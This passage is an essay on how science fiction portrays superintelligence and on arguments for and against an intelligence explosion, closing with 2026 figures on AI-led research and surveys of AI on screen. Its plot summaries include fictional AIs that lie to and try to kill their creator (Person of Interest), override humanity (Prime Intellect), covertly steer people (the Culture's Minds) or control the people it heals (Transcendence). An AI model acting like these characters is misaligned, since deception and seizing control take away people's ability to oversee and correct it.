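A writer can also let the event happen during the story but follow a character it leaves behind. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds this method in stories much older than Vinge's essay. In Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), Earth drifts out of a region of space that has been slowing every brain on the planet. People become geniuses, some animals begin to reason, and one of the main characters, a farmhand of low intelligence, becomes roughly as intelligent as an average person was before the change. Anderson's region of space resembles Vinge's Slow Zone, and Vinge had grown up reading Anderson.

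Greg Bear used outsiders of this kind when he expanded "Blood Music" into a novel (1985). Intelligent cells absorb nearly everyone in North America. Suzy McKenzie, a young woman whom other people consider slow, remains unchanged and wanders through an empty New York. She does not understand what has happened, and Bear does not need her to. He gives a closer view of the cells through Michael Bernard, an infected scientist in an isolated laboratory in Germany, who talks with those in his own body. Their messages to him are simple because he is much slower than they are, so Bear never has to show how they talk to one another.

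*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) gave this technique its fullest treatment. The novel follows three generations of a family, beginning with Manfred Macx, who gives away business ideas in early 21st-century Amsterdam. To keep up, Manfred has to take in more than a megabyte of text and several gigabytes of audio and video every day. In the first chapter he gets a call from a badly spoken AI that says it belongs to the KGB and wants to defect. The caller turns out to be a group of lobsters whose brains researchers have copied into a computer. At this stage a clever person can still more or less follow events.

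The family then misses the most important changes. Manfred's daughter, Amber, leaves for a nearby brown dwarf with a crew of copied human minds, aboard a ship that Stross describes as the size of a Coke can. The lasers that push the ship shut down without warning, stranding the crew three light-years from home. By the time a version of Amber returns, machine descendants of human civilisation, which people call the Vile Offspring, are taking the inner planets apart to build computers. Most of the humans in the later chapters live near Saturn and are trying to decide how far away to flee.

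Stross used two comparisons to show how far the Vile Offspring exceed humans. When they have finished converting the solar system, he wrote, they will have as much brainpower as six billion people around every star in the Milky Way. If the galaxy has 100 billion stars, that comes to 600 billion billion people. They have converted barely one per cent of the mass so far, and he calls them still stupid. This comparison measures only quantity. His other comparison suggests a difference in kind. It is with tapeworms, which cannot understand what their hosts are talking about but depend on the hosts' bodies to stay alive.

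The people at Saturn have to plan against an enemy whose intentions they can't guess. One of them suggests an attack might look like a credit bubble, a strange new religion or a perverse election result. She lists things humans already do to themselves, because those are the only signs people could recognise. Ordinary people also can't take part in the Vile Offspring's economic system, Economics 2.0, so the family needs a go-between to pay its way out.

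The go-between is Aineko, who starts the book as Manfred's robot cat and ends it as something like a god. In one scene, Aineko's cat body turns a child's spear to glass, and the child's mother, Rita, recoils because she knows what it is. Stross explains that the cat body exists only to give people something to talk to. Most authors do the same with superhuman characters, but few describe it so frankly.

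Distance protects the humans in *Accelerando*. The Vile Offspring exchange so much data with one another that travelling far from the Sun would cut them off, so they tend to stay near it. Manfred thinks this is also why older alien minds have not filled the galaxy. *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, an online essay, describes the book as a gradual rise of machine intelligence that goes fairly well for people. Stross did call the first part "Slow Takeoff". "Nice" seems generous, since his characters end up fleeing the solar system, although they do escape.

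### Give the machines reasons to keep us around

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, humans and superintelligences live together. Thirty trillion people live in comfort on starships and on Orbitals, enormous rings that circle stars, and computers called Minds look after almost all of them. Banks told Jude Roberts in a 2010 interview that he invented the Culture because he wanted a hero who was very good at war to be on the side of the good guys, and needed a decent society that would employ him. He read Moravec's *Mind Children* a year or two after it was published and did not recall it changing his mind about anything.

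In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks wrote that starships do not need humans to run them. He put humans' status somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites", and gave the same status to drones, independent robots about as clever as people. The Culture could obviously build better machines than these human-level ones, but it has drones because it values them as citizens. It does not need robot servants, because it automates dull work with machines too simple to be conscious.

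Banks gave two main reasons why the Minds stay friendly. First, AIs have designed the Culture's AIs for nearly all of its nine thousand years, but within broad limits that make new AIs want to live, experience things and understand. Second, such a mind would find conquest boring, because a galaxy full of unpredictable people is more interesting to a curious mind. Banks imagined a machine that turns the whole universe into copies of itself, and asked where the fun would be in that.

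The curiosity argument alone would not reassure everyone, because a scientist can find mice interesting without being kind to them. The reassurance comes mostly from how the machines were designed. Banks assumed that somebody got the design right at the start and that the machines preserved it in their successors. A few AIs still turn out badly, and the Culture offers them redesign, a smaller role or exile.

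Although machines in the Culture have been designing machines for nine thousand years, Banks said that it reached a fairly steady state thousands of years ago, and that important advances still happen but hardly affect daily life. Civilisations that want to go further can Sublime, which means leaving the material universe for a higher existence. He told Roberts that the Culture has put this off because it would be selfish to leave while there is still good to do. So the Minds have a limit too, well above ours, and Banks did not show directly what lies beyond it.

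The drawback of all this comfort is that human effort matters less. Banks said that people in the Culture make art for pleasure, knowing that almost any Mind could do it better. They may also have little real power. *The Culture*, an online guide, notes that characters in several novels wonder whether the Minds secretly steer the Culture's democracy. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, treats the Minds as key to both the Culture's philosophy and its limits, since they govern the worlds where its citizens live.

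Banks built plots around this weakness. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture sends Gurgeh, a bored champion, to compete in a game that decides who rules a cruel empire. He risks his life and plays brilliantly, then learns that the Minds used him to bring the empire down and that one of his companions was not the harmless drone it seemed. The story still depends on his feelings and choices, even though cleverer minds planned his role. The Minds also make mistakes. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture has caused a terrible civil war by interfering in another society, and must live with the guilt.

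In *Excession* (1996), Banks put the Minds at the centre. In *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, Fetlińska calls them the novel's protagonists and quotes the critic David Pattie, who wrote that the main plot is "played out over" the humans' heads. A perfectly black sphere, apparently older than the universe, appears in space, and starships with names such as *Serious Callers Only* and *Shoot Them Later* discuss it in long exchanges of messages, while some of them plot to start a war.

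These messages are great fun to read, but they do not sound much like superintelligence. The Minds gossip, sulk, show off and keep secrets from their friends. Banks says they spend their free time exploring imaginary universes they design, which is far more absorbing than reality, but he can only describe this from outside. The sphere is as far beyond the Minds as they are beyond us, which puts them in the position of baffled humans and makes them much easier to write.

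### Show the takeoff

Very few writers closely follow a machine as it becomes more intelligent than us. Roger Williams did in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994. The novel opens in a future where nobody goes hungry and nobody can die, because a supercomputer called Prime Intellect will not allow either. Caroline, the heroine, passes the time by getting as close to death as she can. Williams then goes back to show how Prime Intellect came to power.

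Prime Intellect's designer, Lawrence, has given it Asimov's Three Laws. It discovers that it can use a strange physical effect in its chips to rearrange matter at a distance, and then to build more of itself. The First Law forbids standing by while people come to harm. For Asimov's robots, that meant pulling people out of danger nearby, but Prime Intellect has to save everyone it can reach, which is now all of humanity. It cures the dying and eventually rebuilds the world in a form where nothing can hurt people. Lawrence argues with it but has less and less say.

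Williams could show all this directly because Prime Intellect's power grows far more than its wisdom. It follows a few simple rules to their conclusion, and a reader can work out each step, but this doesn't show what a machine with subtler aims would do. Williams, too, has to remove the superintelligence to finish the story, which ends with Prime Intellect gone and two people starting again in the wilderness.

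### Fast minds and better minds

An author can portray a fast mind by taking more time to write, so the question is which of these books attempt more than that. Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" (1959) shows how far a first-person account can easily go. Its narrator, Charlie Gordon, is a man with a low IQ who writes reports whose spelling and ideas improve after an operation and then decline. At his peak he is a genius, which an intelligent author can imitate for a few pages.

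| Work | What kind of superhuman mind does it have? | What do readers see of its thinking? |
|---|---|---|
| *Neuromancer* | Apparently better in kind, after the merger | A short conversation |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Better in kind (the Powers) | Its effects, and fragments in Pham's head |
| *Marooned in Realtime* | Unknown | Nothing |
| *Singularity Sky* | Better in kind | Its orders to humans |
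| *Blood Music* | Better in kind, from vast numbers of joined cells | Simple messages to one man |
| *Accelerando* | Better in kind (the Vile Offspring), and also copied human minds | Almost nothing of the Vile Offspring, but plenty of the copies |
| The Culture novels | Better in kind, and enormously fast | Conversation that reads like very clever people |
| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | Mostly fast and powerful | Much of its reasoning, which follows simple rules |

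In one chapter of *Accelerando*, Rita sets a couple of dozen extra copies of her thoughts to work on a problem during a meeting. Amber's election campaign lasts about three minutes and employs some six million copies of her. Both do far more thinking than any human being could, yet Rita spends the meeting quarrelling with a man she likes. Stross can write from Rita's point of view because her extra copies still think like her, but he never tries to write from the point of view of the Vile Offspring.

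In general, the more a mind in these books differs from ours in kind, the less of its thinking appears on the page. The Culture's Minds seem to be an exception because Banks lets them talk like us, but he asks readers to take the rest of their thinking on trust.

Most of the techniques also put the human-level viewpoint in a protected place and keep the superintelligence offstage. The protection may come from a law of physics, a sphere of stopped time, a few light-years of empty space, or the kindness of the machines. People, drones and talking dogs still do most of the speaking in these novels. In older stories, the human-level limit on intelligence applied to the whole universe and needed no explanation, but here it usually covers only one region or period, and the author has to explain it.

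## Why do some writers reject the intelligence explosion?

Some science fiction writers do not expect machines to overtake us at all. Stross followed *Accelerando* with an essay telling readers not to mistake the novel for his forecast. Ted Chiang, an American author of prize-winning short stories, wrote "Understand" (1991) about a man who redesigns his own mind. Thirty years later, he argued that computers won't do the same.

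In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers restated Good's argument so that a critic can attack each premise separately:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as a person.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, or superintelligence.
4. So there will be AI++.

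Chalmers allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for the later steps. He also qualified every premise with "absent defeaters." A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their abilities, such as a disaster, a ban, or a lack of interest in building the next machine.

### Chiang: can a mind make itself cleverer?

Chiang's essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (The New Yorker, March 2021) mainly attacks the steps from AI to AI+ and from AI+ to AI++. He compared Good's paragraph with an 11th-century proof of God's existence. Anselm of Canterbury had defined God as the greatest conceivable being and argued that such a being must exist, since it would be less great if it didn't. Chiang thought Good was also trying to draw a large conclusion from a definition. The comparison is a little unfair to Good, who gave separate reasons for thinking that people could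 build his machine, but Chiang's complaint does apply to the word "unquestionably".

Chiang then asked what a mind would need to improve itself, and one answer is an understanding of how it works. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still can't fully explain what it does. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and Chiang suspected that we will need most of them to understand the worm. If understanding a brain requires a far larger brain, any mind would have trouble understanding itself.

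His other example comes from programming. A compiler is a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Suppose a programmer writes a compiler that produces unusually fast programs. A compiler is itself a program, so the new one can translate its own code and come out faster. But if it does this again, it produces the same program, because its method hasn't changed, and somebody needs a new idea to improve it further.

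Chiang did accept that human civilisation improves itself. People invent tools for thinking, such as written language and better ways of writing numbers, and others use these tools to invent more. This process doesn't require any one person's brain to become cleverer, and nobody could carry it out alone. Olsen writes in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang concluded that the more we examine the assumptions behind an intelligence explosion, "the less plausible" it becomes.

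The economist Robin Hanson had raised a similar doubt ten years earlier in a post called "The Betterness Explosion". He suggested that "intelligence" may be little more than a name for being good at many mental tasks. If so, no single improvement would make a machine better at everything, and it would have to collect thousands of small ones, as people do.

Chalmers replied that his argument does not require a single quantity called intelligence. It requires only one self-reinforcing ability, such as the ability to design AI systems, that tends to improve other abilities as it grows. A machine could be bad at poetry and still start an intelligence explosion if it was good enough at AI research.

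He also replied to the worm example. He expected AI to come from an "extendible" method, one that people can push further to get a more intelligent system. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't get a cleverer child by trying harder. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning method or run it for longer. This has been true of language models, which laboratories have made much more capable by adding data and computing power, while understanding little of what goes on inside them.

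Chiang's point about civilisation may even support the case for an intelligence explosion. If progress comes from large societies of thinkers, an AI that anyone can copy could supply one quickly. The Dutch writer and editor Jetse de Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, agrees with Chiang that improvement happens at the level of civilisation, but objects that "there is more than one way to Rome". Chiang's compiler stops improving because it works alone and never produces a new idea. It is therefore weak evidence about a million AI researchers who read one another's papers, although a million copies of one mind might share the same blind spots.

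Chalmers's reply is weakest on the final step to AI++. There he relied on what he called a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Even if this is true, the design problems may get harder faster than the designers get better. Suppose that each new machine works 10% faster than the last, but finding the next improvement takes 20% more work. Each round then takes about 9% longer than the one before, and the eleventh takes about 2.4 times as long as the first. The machines keep improving, but more and more slowly, so there is no explosion. Neither Chiang nor Chalmers established whether real research is like this.

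Chiang also objects to the fear of superintelligence. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that most fears about technology are really fears about "how capitalism will use technology against us". Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity* (2012) distinguishes the thesis that an explosion will happen from the thesis that the resulting machines will be unfriendly. Chiang's remark bears on the second thesis, so an explosion could still happen even if he is right.

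### Stross: who would want one?

Charles Stross wrote *Three arguments against the singularity* in June 2011 because readers of *Accelerando* kept writing to him as if he believed in the singularity. He summarized his view as "Santa Claus doesn't exist", but in the full essay he admitted that he couldn't prove a sudden intelligence explosion impossible and was only guessing at the odds.

Stross disputed the premise that there will be AI. He argued that superintelligence would require human-equivalent AI first, and that nobody has much reason to build one. Human intelligence developed in human bodies, and evolution kept it because it helped primates survive. Most of its features are of no use to a machine, or to a company that wants useful work from one, so he expected engineers to leave out the need for sleep, the laziness, the moods, and "motivations of its own". Stross did not want his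 self-driving car to argue about where to go, or an abandoned software project to sue him for maintenance.

Stross thought that ethics might also stop work on human-level machines. If a program is conscious, switching it off may be murder, and breeding thousands of such programs to find the best one might be genocide. Governments already restrict research on human embryos, and he expected they might restrict this work too.

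Stross did describe a kind of AI that people might want, based on a suggestion by the novelist Karl Schroeder. Its sense of self would be attached to its owner, so it would feel the owner's needs as its own. Stross used the idea in his novel *Rule 34* (2011). He thought such an AI would be extremely unlikely to make itself superintelligent.

This argument applies to Data as much as to Skynet. If Stross is right, engineers will never build the proud, lonely or rebellious robots of older fiction, at human level or any other. He expected machines to have "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". The human-level ceiling would then be wrong for a different reason, because machines would become very useful without becoming people.

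Readers found weak points in Stross's argument within hours. One wrote that he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a conscious AI tomorrow if they could. Stross's argument works only if every group able to build such a machine declines, since one group is enough to build it. Another reader pointed out that Stross had considered only AI modeled on humans. Good's argument requires a machine skilled at designing machines, and such a machine could lack laziness, moods and perhaps consciousness. Chalmers likewise defined AI by what it can do and left consciousness aside.

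Schroeder's design has the same gap as Asimov's Second Law. An AI that adopts its owner's wishes won't improve itself for its own sake, but it will if its owner wants a cleverer assistant, as many owners would.

Stross's other two arguments concern mind uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, and the idea that we already live in a simulation. He thought that uploading would cause a terrible religious war and that uploaded people would miss their bodies, but he conceded that it was "not obviously impossible". Chalmers expected AI mainly because blind evolution had produced human intelligence, so engineers should be able to produce it deliberately, and because people will eventually be able to copy a working brain. Stross's concession damages his case because a copied brain would be a human-equivalent AI, with the laziness and moods included, and people might pay a great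 deal for it if it offered a chance of surviving death.

In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen questions how confident sceptics should be. He could understand someone who put the chance of artificial intelligence at 20%, but he would find 1% hard to take seriously, because so low a figure would require a deep insight into how human thought differs from computing, and nobody has one. Stross gave no figure, so Nielsen's argument counts against him only if by "unlikely" he meant something close to 1%.

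The best part of Stross's case may be its focus on what people want. Chalmers thought the main obstacles to a singularity would probably be motivation rather than capacity. His premises hold only if there are no defeaters, such as a general lack of interest in building AI. On this reading, Stross and Chalmers disagree more about what investors will want than about what machines can do.

The novelist Ramez Naam made the same prediction in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, which he first posted on Stross's blog. He wrote that very little work was being done on AI with a general, humanlike mind because there was little incentive for it. He added that such an AI, if built, would be unlikely to improve suddenly. Naam writes novels about brain implants and uploaded minds and taught at Singularity University, so people tended to assume that he believed in the singularity.

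### Mundane science fiction

Other writers objected to the idea's effect on fiction. In 2004 the novelist Geoff Ryman and his students at the Clarion West writing workshop wrote a manifesto for what they called Mundane science fiction. They wanted stories set on Earth or nearby, in futures that might really happen.

Ryman later guest-edited an issue of the British magazine *Interzone* on these lines. His rules, printed in *Interzone Goes Mundane* (Adams, 2007), excluded faster-than-light travel, aliens, time travel, parallel universes, immortality and telepathy. Ryman called these inventions "powerful myths" that might be drowning out more important ideas. *Mundane SF* (2008), his editorial for the issue with Elisabeth Vonarburg, compares the rules to those of the Dogme film-makers, who gave up certain techniques in the hope of making better films.

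Superintelligence is not on that list, but *Interzone*'s submission guidelines had a longer one that also ruled out conscious computers, tiny robots and uploaded minds. In *On Mundane SF* (2007), the mathematician and cyberpunk novelist Rudy Rucker named his own novel *Software* as an example of Mundane fiction. A reader told him that it broke the rules because it is about conscious robots and downloaded minds.

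The programmer Julian Todd, who gave Ryman the original idea, defended it in the comments under Rucker's post. He compared science fiction to a museum he had visited in Bangkok, where every statue showed the Buddha in one of three postures. He said science fiction characters kept breaking physical laws, meeting helpful aliens or "downloading our brains into cyberspace" to escape the future that scientists consider likely. He wanted stories in which that future arrives and nobody can escape it. Rucker called this the most cogent defence he had seen, but said he would go on writing escape literature.

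The Mundanes do not dispute any particular premise. Their ban on conscious computers comes closest to denying that there will be AI, but as a reader of Rucker's blog noted, they said only that such computers were very unlikely. Superintelligence is also out of place on their list, because no known law of nature rules out a mind cleverer than ours, whereas faster-than-light travel conflicts with relativity. Rucker added that science changes greatly over time, and that a Mundane writer in the year 1000 would have wanted stories about alchemy and the papacy.

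Todd's complaint about lifeboats is fair to stories in which everyone uploads and lives happily for ever, but much less fair to Good's idea, which includes no promise of rescue. In *Accelerando*, for example, the machines take apart the planets that people were living on.

Ryman allowed writers convinced that one of the banned inventions is coming to write Mundane fiction by setting the story before it arrives. Vinge's *Rainbows End* is likewise set before the Singularity. Vinge also thought seriously about futures without one. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, describes his "Wheel of Time", in which disasters repeatedly destroy civilisation and the survivors rebuild it. He still considered the Singularity the most likely near-future outcome, barring catastrophe.

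Ryman wanted writers to imagine change. He told Locus magazine, in the interview *Geoff Ryman* (2011), that Mundane fiction was about "total social change". A story about cheap, clever, obedient software that takes over most office work would fit that aim, and it might be set only a few years before Good's machine appears.

### "The Rapture for nerds"

In Christian belief, especially among American evangelicals, the Rapture is the moment when Christ takes the faithful up to heaven. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces "the Rapture for nerds" to a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). The phrase caught on, usually as "the rapture of the nerds", which Stross and Cory Doctorow used as the title of a comic novel in 2012.

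Belief in the intelligence explosion resembles religious belief. Believers expect a great event within their lifetimes, after which a mind of godlike power may abolish death for those who are ready. Chiang compared the reasoning to Anselm's argument for the existence of God. Stross ended his 2011 essay by saying that he was done with "computational theology", and a week later he traced the idea to Nikolai Fyodorov, a 19th-century Russian Orthodox librarian who hoped that science would one day raise the dead.

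One believer came close to confirming the critics' view that people expect a singularity because they hope for one. In the collection *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a contributor placed the belief in a long history of similar hopes, then said he considered a singularity highly likely because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He feared that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save us. That fear is a good reason to hope for a singularity, but it isn't evidence that one will happen.

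The charge concerns why people believe the argument, so it does not address any of Chalmers's premises. In the online discussion of Stross's piece on Fyodorov *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, one reader called the charge guilt by association and asked whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was one. Good's version of the argument also lacks most of the religious features. He promised nobody eternal life, and his condition that the machine be docile suggests that he thought an intelligence explosion could go badly.

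The comparison is still somewhat useful as a warning. People who badly want something to be true tend to check the evidence less carefully, and a predicted date that always falls within the believer's lifetime deserves suspicion. But the same caution applies to people who would find it frightening or embarrassing to believe in a superintelligence.

MacLeod's novel supports the joke less well than the joke's fans suppose, because in its world the event that people mock as the Rapture has already happened. Shalizi, in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, describes the novel as an anarcho-communist space opera about, among other things, conflicts between intelligent species. One of those species is the posthumans who have settled at Jupiter, and the heroine thinks they are so dangerous that she wants to destroy them.

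Stross objected partly to what other novelists did with the idea. Canavan (2008) quotes his complaint that many writers had misunderstood Vinge, and that the singularity had become "magic pixie dust that could do anything". A writer can share this complaint and still accept every premise of Good's argument.

### AI research in 2026

When Chiang and Stross wrote, nobody could measure how much AI was contributing to its own improvement, but by 2026 some companies were trying. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the estimate is not independent.

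Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling in the speed of research. The two findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the time, making research only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do half the work. In practice, Claude's work takes time, but Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

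Cunningham and colleagues judged in a 2026 paper that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. A loop sustains itself if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring another improvement at least as big. If each improvement brings a smaller one, AI still speeds up AI research but does not set off an explosion, because the effect fades and progress continues only while people keep adding money, chips and their own work.

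Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had made a much bolder claim in July, saying that we are "in the singularity". In Vinge's sense, this would mean that superhuman minds were already here. Neither Anthropic's figures nor the paper by Cunningham and colleagues supports that. Altman's remark is easier to defend if he meant only that technology is changing very fast, which is roughly how Stiegler's character used the word in 1989. Naam also remained unconvinced. In his September article "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", he interpreted the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

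The objection about incentives has fared worst. Naam wrote that little serious work was under way, and Stross doubted that people would want a conscious machine with a humanlike mind and a will of its own. Companies now compete to build systems that can do a researcher's job, and they publish their progress. Stross was closer to the truth than Naam, since he expected people to want machines for humanlike tasks. But such machines turn out to be able to help design their successors, so his doubts about humanlike AI are now a weak objection to Good's argument.

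Chiang's compiler example also looks weaker, because Claude contributes to work on later models. But his larger claim has held up, since Claude works inside a company full of people, computers and other copies of Claude, which is much closer to a society improving its tools than to one mind rewriting itself. Good's argument depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, and the evidence doesn't settle that. If Claude's share of the work kept rising but research did not speed up, Chiang would have a strong case that the remaining problems were getting harder.

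The religious comparison is about motives, so no measurement can refute it. However, it fits a claim that includes percentages and dates less well than it fit the hopes of the 1990s. The Mundane writers need to revise their position the least, because they asked for stories about likely futures, and software that does a quarter of a laboratory's research now belongs in such stories.

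## How much did fiction as a whole change?

The novelists and critics who argued about the intelligence explosion make up a small part of science fiction. To find out whether the rest changed, someone would have to take a random sample of stories from each decade and record whether any machine in them far surpasses people. Nobody seems to have done this. Two surveys come fairly close, although one was mainly a study of the gender of fictional machines and the other was mainly meant to help engineers explain their work to the public.

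### Machine characters on film and television

Chris Noessel, a designer who runs the website Sci-fi interfaces, had listed 327 AI characters from films and television by April 2019. The earliest is the robot in *Metropolis* (1927), and the latest date from 2018. In *Gendered AI*, a series of posts on the site based on this list, he labelled each character as a narrow, general or super AI. His "general" and "super" labels correspond closely to human-level AI and superintelligence.

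Noessel found that the "overwhelming majority" of the characters were general AIs. He doesn't give a percentage, but he wrote elsewhere on Sci-fi interfaces that there were so few superintelligences that a pattern among them could be noise. Their shortage is more striking because he tagged characters by how they end up, so a machine that starts at human level and finishes far beyond it should count as a super AI.

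Counting characters favours human-level AI, though. A film about one superintelligence and five human-level androids adds one character to the superintelligent group and five to the human-level group, even if the superintelligence drives the whole plot.

Noessel's earlier survey avoids this problem because it counts stories. He tagged each film or series with the lesson or lessons about AI that a viewer might take from it. Sci-fi interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018) ranks 35 of these lessons by how often they appear. The most common is that AI will be a useful servant. The idea that AI will evolve too quickly for people to manage comes ninth, and the idea that AIs will live and work alongside us as regular citizens comes twelfth. Runaway growth is therefore a fairly common subject on screen, even though few characters are superintelligent.

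This count has the opposite bias, because it gives all of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* the same weight as one *Avengers* film. Noessel observed that audiences have probably spent much more time thinking about Data's wish to be human than about the robot Ultron's wish to destroy humanity. If he had counted hours on screen, human-level characters would probably have made up a larger share.

Both surveys depend on one man's judgement. Noessel says he is not a data scientist, concentrated on well-known titles, and watched only what he could follow in English. He may have mislabelled some characters, but only a great many mistakes could turn an overwhelming majority into a minority.

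More recently, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, used software to group the words in plot synopses of 113 films about AI, but they did not record how intelligent the machines were. The two largest groups made up about half of the text that the software could classify. One comes mainly from *Star Wars* and has words such as "ship", "fight" and "rebel". The other comes mainly from the *Terminator* films and similar stories, and has words such as "gun", "shoot" and "run". The researchers interpret the AIs in both groups as individuals that help or attack people. A group about computers in governments and armies, which includes *WarGames* and *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, made up only 8%.

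An action film may take more words to summarise than a film about a computer in a bunker. The result is still what one would expect if film-makers usually show machines as characters who can move around.

### Did the mix change over time?

Noessel's count of characters combines ninety years, so it can't show a trend. His earlier survey, Sci-fi interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018), divides AI on screen into periods, though none of his labels for them mentions superintelligence. He called the 1940s and 1950s an era of optimism about robots, followed by fear of machine dictators and then a long run of "plain old evil AI" that lasted until about 2005. He found no dominant theme after that, only a boom in stories about AI from 2013.

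The newest trend he saw was towards AI that deceives us, either with fake media or as robots that look perfectly human. He suggested that one reason might be that it is cheaper to have someone say that an actor is a robot than to pay for make-up or computer graphics. If so, film-makers were using humanlike machines partly to save money, at a time when the intelligence explosion was better known than ever.

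*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) gives the best figures by period. The researchers asked seven members of Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan (six critics and a writer) to choose AIs from fiction. The members chose 115, dating from 1912 to 2019, of which 93 first appeared in novels. Two experts then scored the AIs on qualities such as consciousness, language, learning and human shape, and the researchers used a statistical method to sort them into four types. The percentages in the table are shares of each period's total.

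| Type of AI | Example | 1912–1945 | 1946–1995 | 1996–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: looks, talks and acts much like a person | Astro Boy | 7 (58%) | 32 (43%) | 7 (24%) |
| Machine: does one job without much intelligence | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 3 (25%) | 9 (12%) | 6 (21%) |
| Buddy: a conscious helper in the form of a vehicle or tool | HAL 9000 | 2 (17%) | 19 (26%) | 5 (17%) |
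| Infrastructure: a networked system that society depends on | Skynet | 0 (0%) | 14 (19%) | 11 (38%) |
| Total | | 12 | 74 | 29 |

In the last period, infrastructure overtakes the human type as the largest group. This is much weaker evidence than it seems that writers were moving away from humanlike robots and towards greater minds.

The table's rows and columns add up correctly, but its totals for the three periods differ from those in the paper's text, which gives 14 works for the first, 64 for the second and 37 for the third. If the text is right, ten works in the table's middle column belong elsewhere, two in the first period and eight in the third. The infrastructure share would still rise between the second and third periods, from at most 22% to at least 30%. But if all eight works moved to the third period had human-type AIs, the human share could be roughly 40% in both the second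 and third periods, and its recent fall would disappear.

The way the experts chose the works is a bigger problem. Osawa and colleagues wanted variety, so when several AIs had similar characteristics, the experts included the original. They would usually have left out a humanlike robot from 2005 because it resembled earlier ones such as Astro Boy and Asimov's robots, whereas a networked machine from 2005 had far fewer predecessors. The human share would therefore tend to fall over time even if writers kept inventing humanlike robots at the same rate.

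The scores also don't measure superhuman ability. Infrastructure AIs scored higher than human-type AIs for learning and for generality, meaning how many kinds of things they can do (an average of 0.79 against 0.41 for generality, on a scale from 0 to 1). But a machine can be versatile and quick to learn without being cleverer than a person, and the most common job for an infrastructure AI was managing facilities. The earliest one, in Shin'ichi Hoshi's *Voice Net* (1970), works through telephones and offers something like today's online recommendations. The growth of real computer networks could explain the increase in such stories even if no writer had heard of Vinge.

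The machine type, whose members are less intelligent than people, also became more common after 1995. If the sample were representative of science fiction, it would show writers moving away from human-level machines, toward both more and less intelligent ones.

The sample also includes few of the novels most relevant to the argument. Osawa and colleagues list 55 works from Japan, 52 from the United States and only three from the United Kingdom, where Banks, MacLeod and Stross all lived. The paper's best evidence is that a kind of AI missing from the sample before 1970 had become common by the end of the period covered. This evidence can't show whether the humanlike robot became less common in fiction as a whole.

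### Machines that outgrow people on screen

Films about the growth of a machine mind show more clearly what the newer idea added. In *Her* (2013), Theodore, a lonely man, falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system. She chooses her name after reading a book of baby names in two hundredths of a second. Much later, he asks if she is talking to anyone else, and she admits that she is talking to 8,316 people and loves 641 of them.

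By then, Samantha and the other operating systems have written an upgrade that lets them run without matter. They soon leave for somewhere Theodore can't follow. Samantha tells him that being with him is like reading a book she loves, but the words are now so far apart that she spends most of her time in the gaps between them.

The operating systems in *Her* improve themselves, as Good expected, but this takes up only a few lines of a love story. In *Untold AI*, Noessel called *Her* the one film in which a general AI becomes a super AI and decides that humans aren't interesting any more. Samantha still cares about Theodore when she leaves, though, so she seems to outgrow him more than lose interest in him.

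In *Transcendence* (2014), an AI researcher named Will Caster explains the idea to an audience. He says that a conscious machine would soon have more analytical power than everyone who has ever lived, and that some scientists call this the Singularity. After an anti-technology group murders him, his wife puts a copy of his mind online. The copy makes a fortune on the stock market, builds an underground laboratory in the desert, and invents tiny machines that heal sick people but also let it control those people. At the end, a virus destroys the copy and most of the world's technology, and people are back in charge.

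The television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) developed its machines over five seasons. A programmer, Harold Finch, builds the Machine after the September 11 attacks to warn the American government about terrorists. It also notices ordinary murders before they happen, and in most episodes Finch and his partner try to prevent one. Finch has severely limited the Machine, so it gives him only a number that identifies a person, and for years it has to erase its memories every night. Earlier versions had lied to him, and one had tried to kill him. In the later seasons, his enemies switch on Samaritan, a rival without those limits, and the two machines fight mostly through the people who work for them.

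*Person of Interest* began as a crime series and gradually became a story about superintelligence, but it kept its human detectives. In a later post on Sci-fi interfaces, Noessel recalled judging it the best story in his survey at representing the science of AI.

Even this series shows the building of the Machine only in flashbacks. Sci-fi interfaces (2018) plausibly suggests this is because building things is slow and repetitive, and the result often doesn't look right until just before the end. An intelligence explosion is even harder to film because it consists almost entirely of design work, most of it done by software at a speed no audience could follow. A director can show the machine before and after, or have a character describe what happened, as Samantha does.

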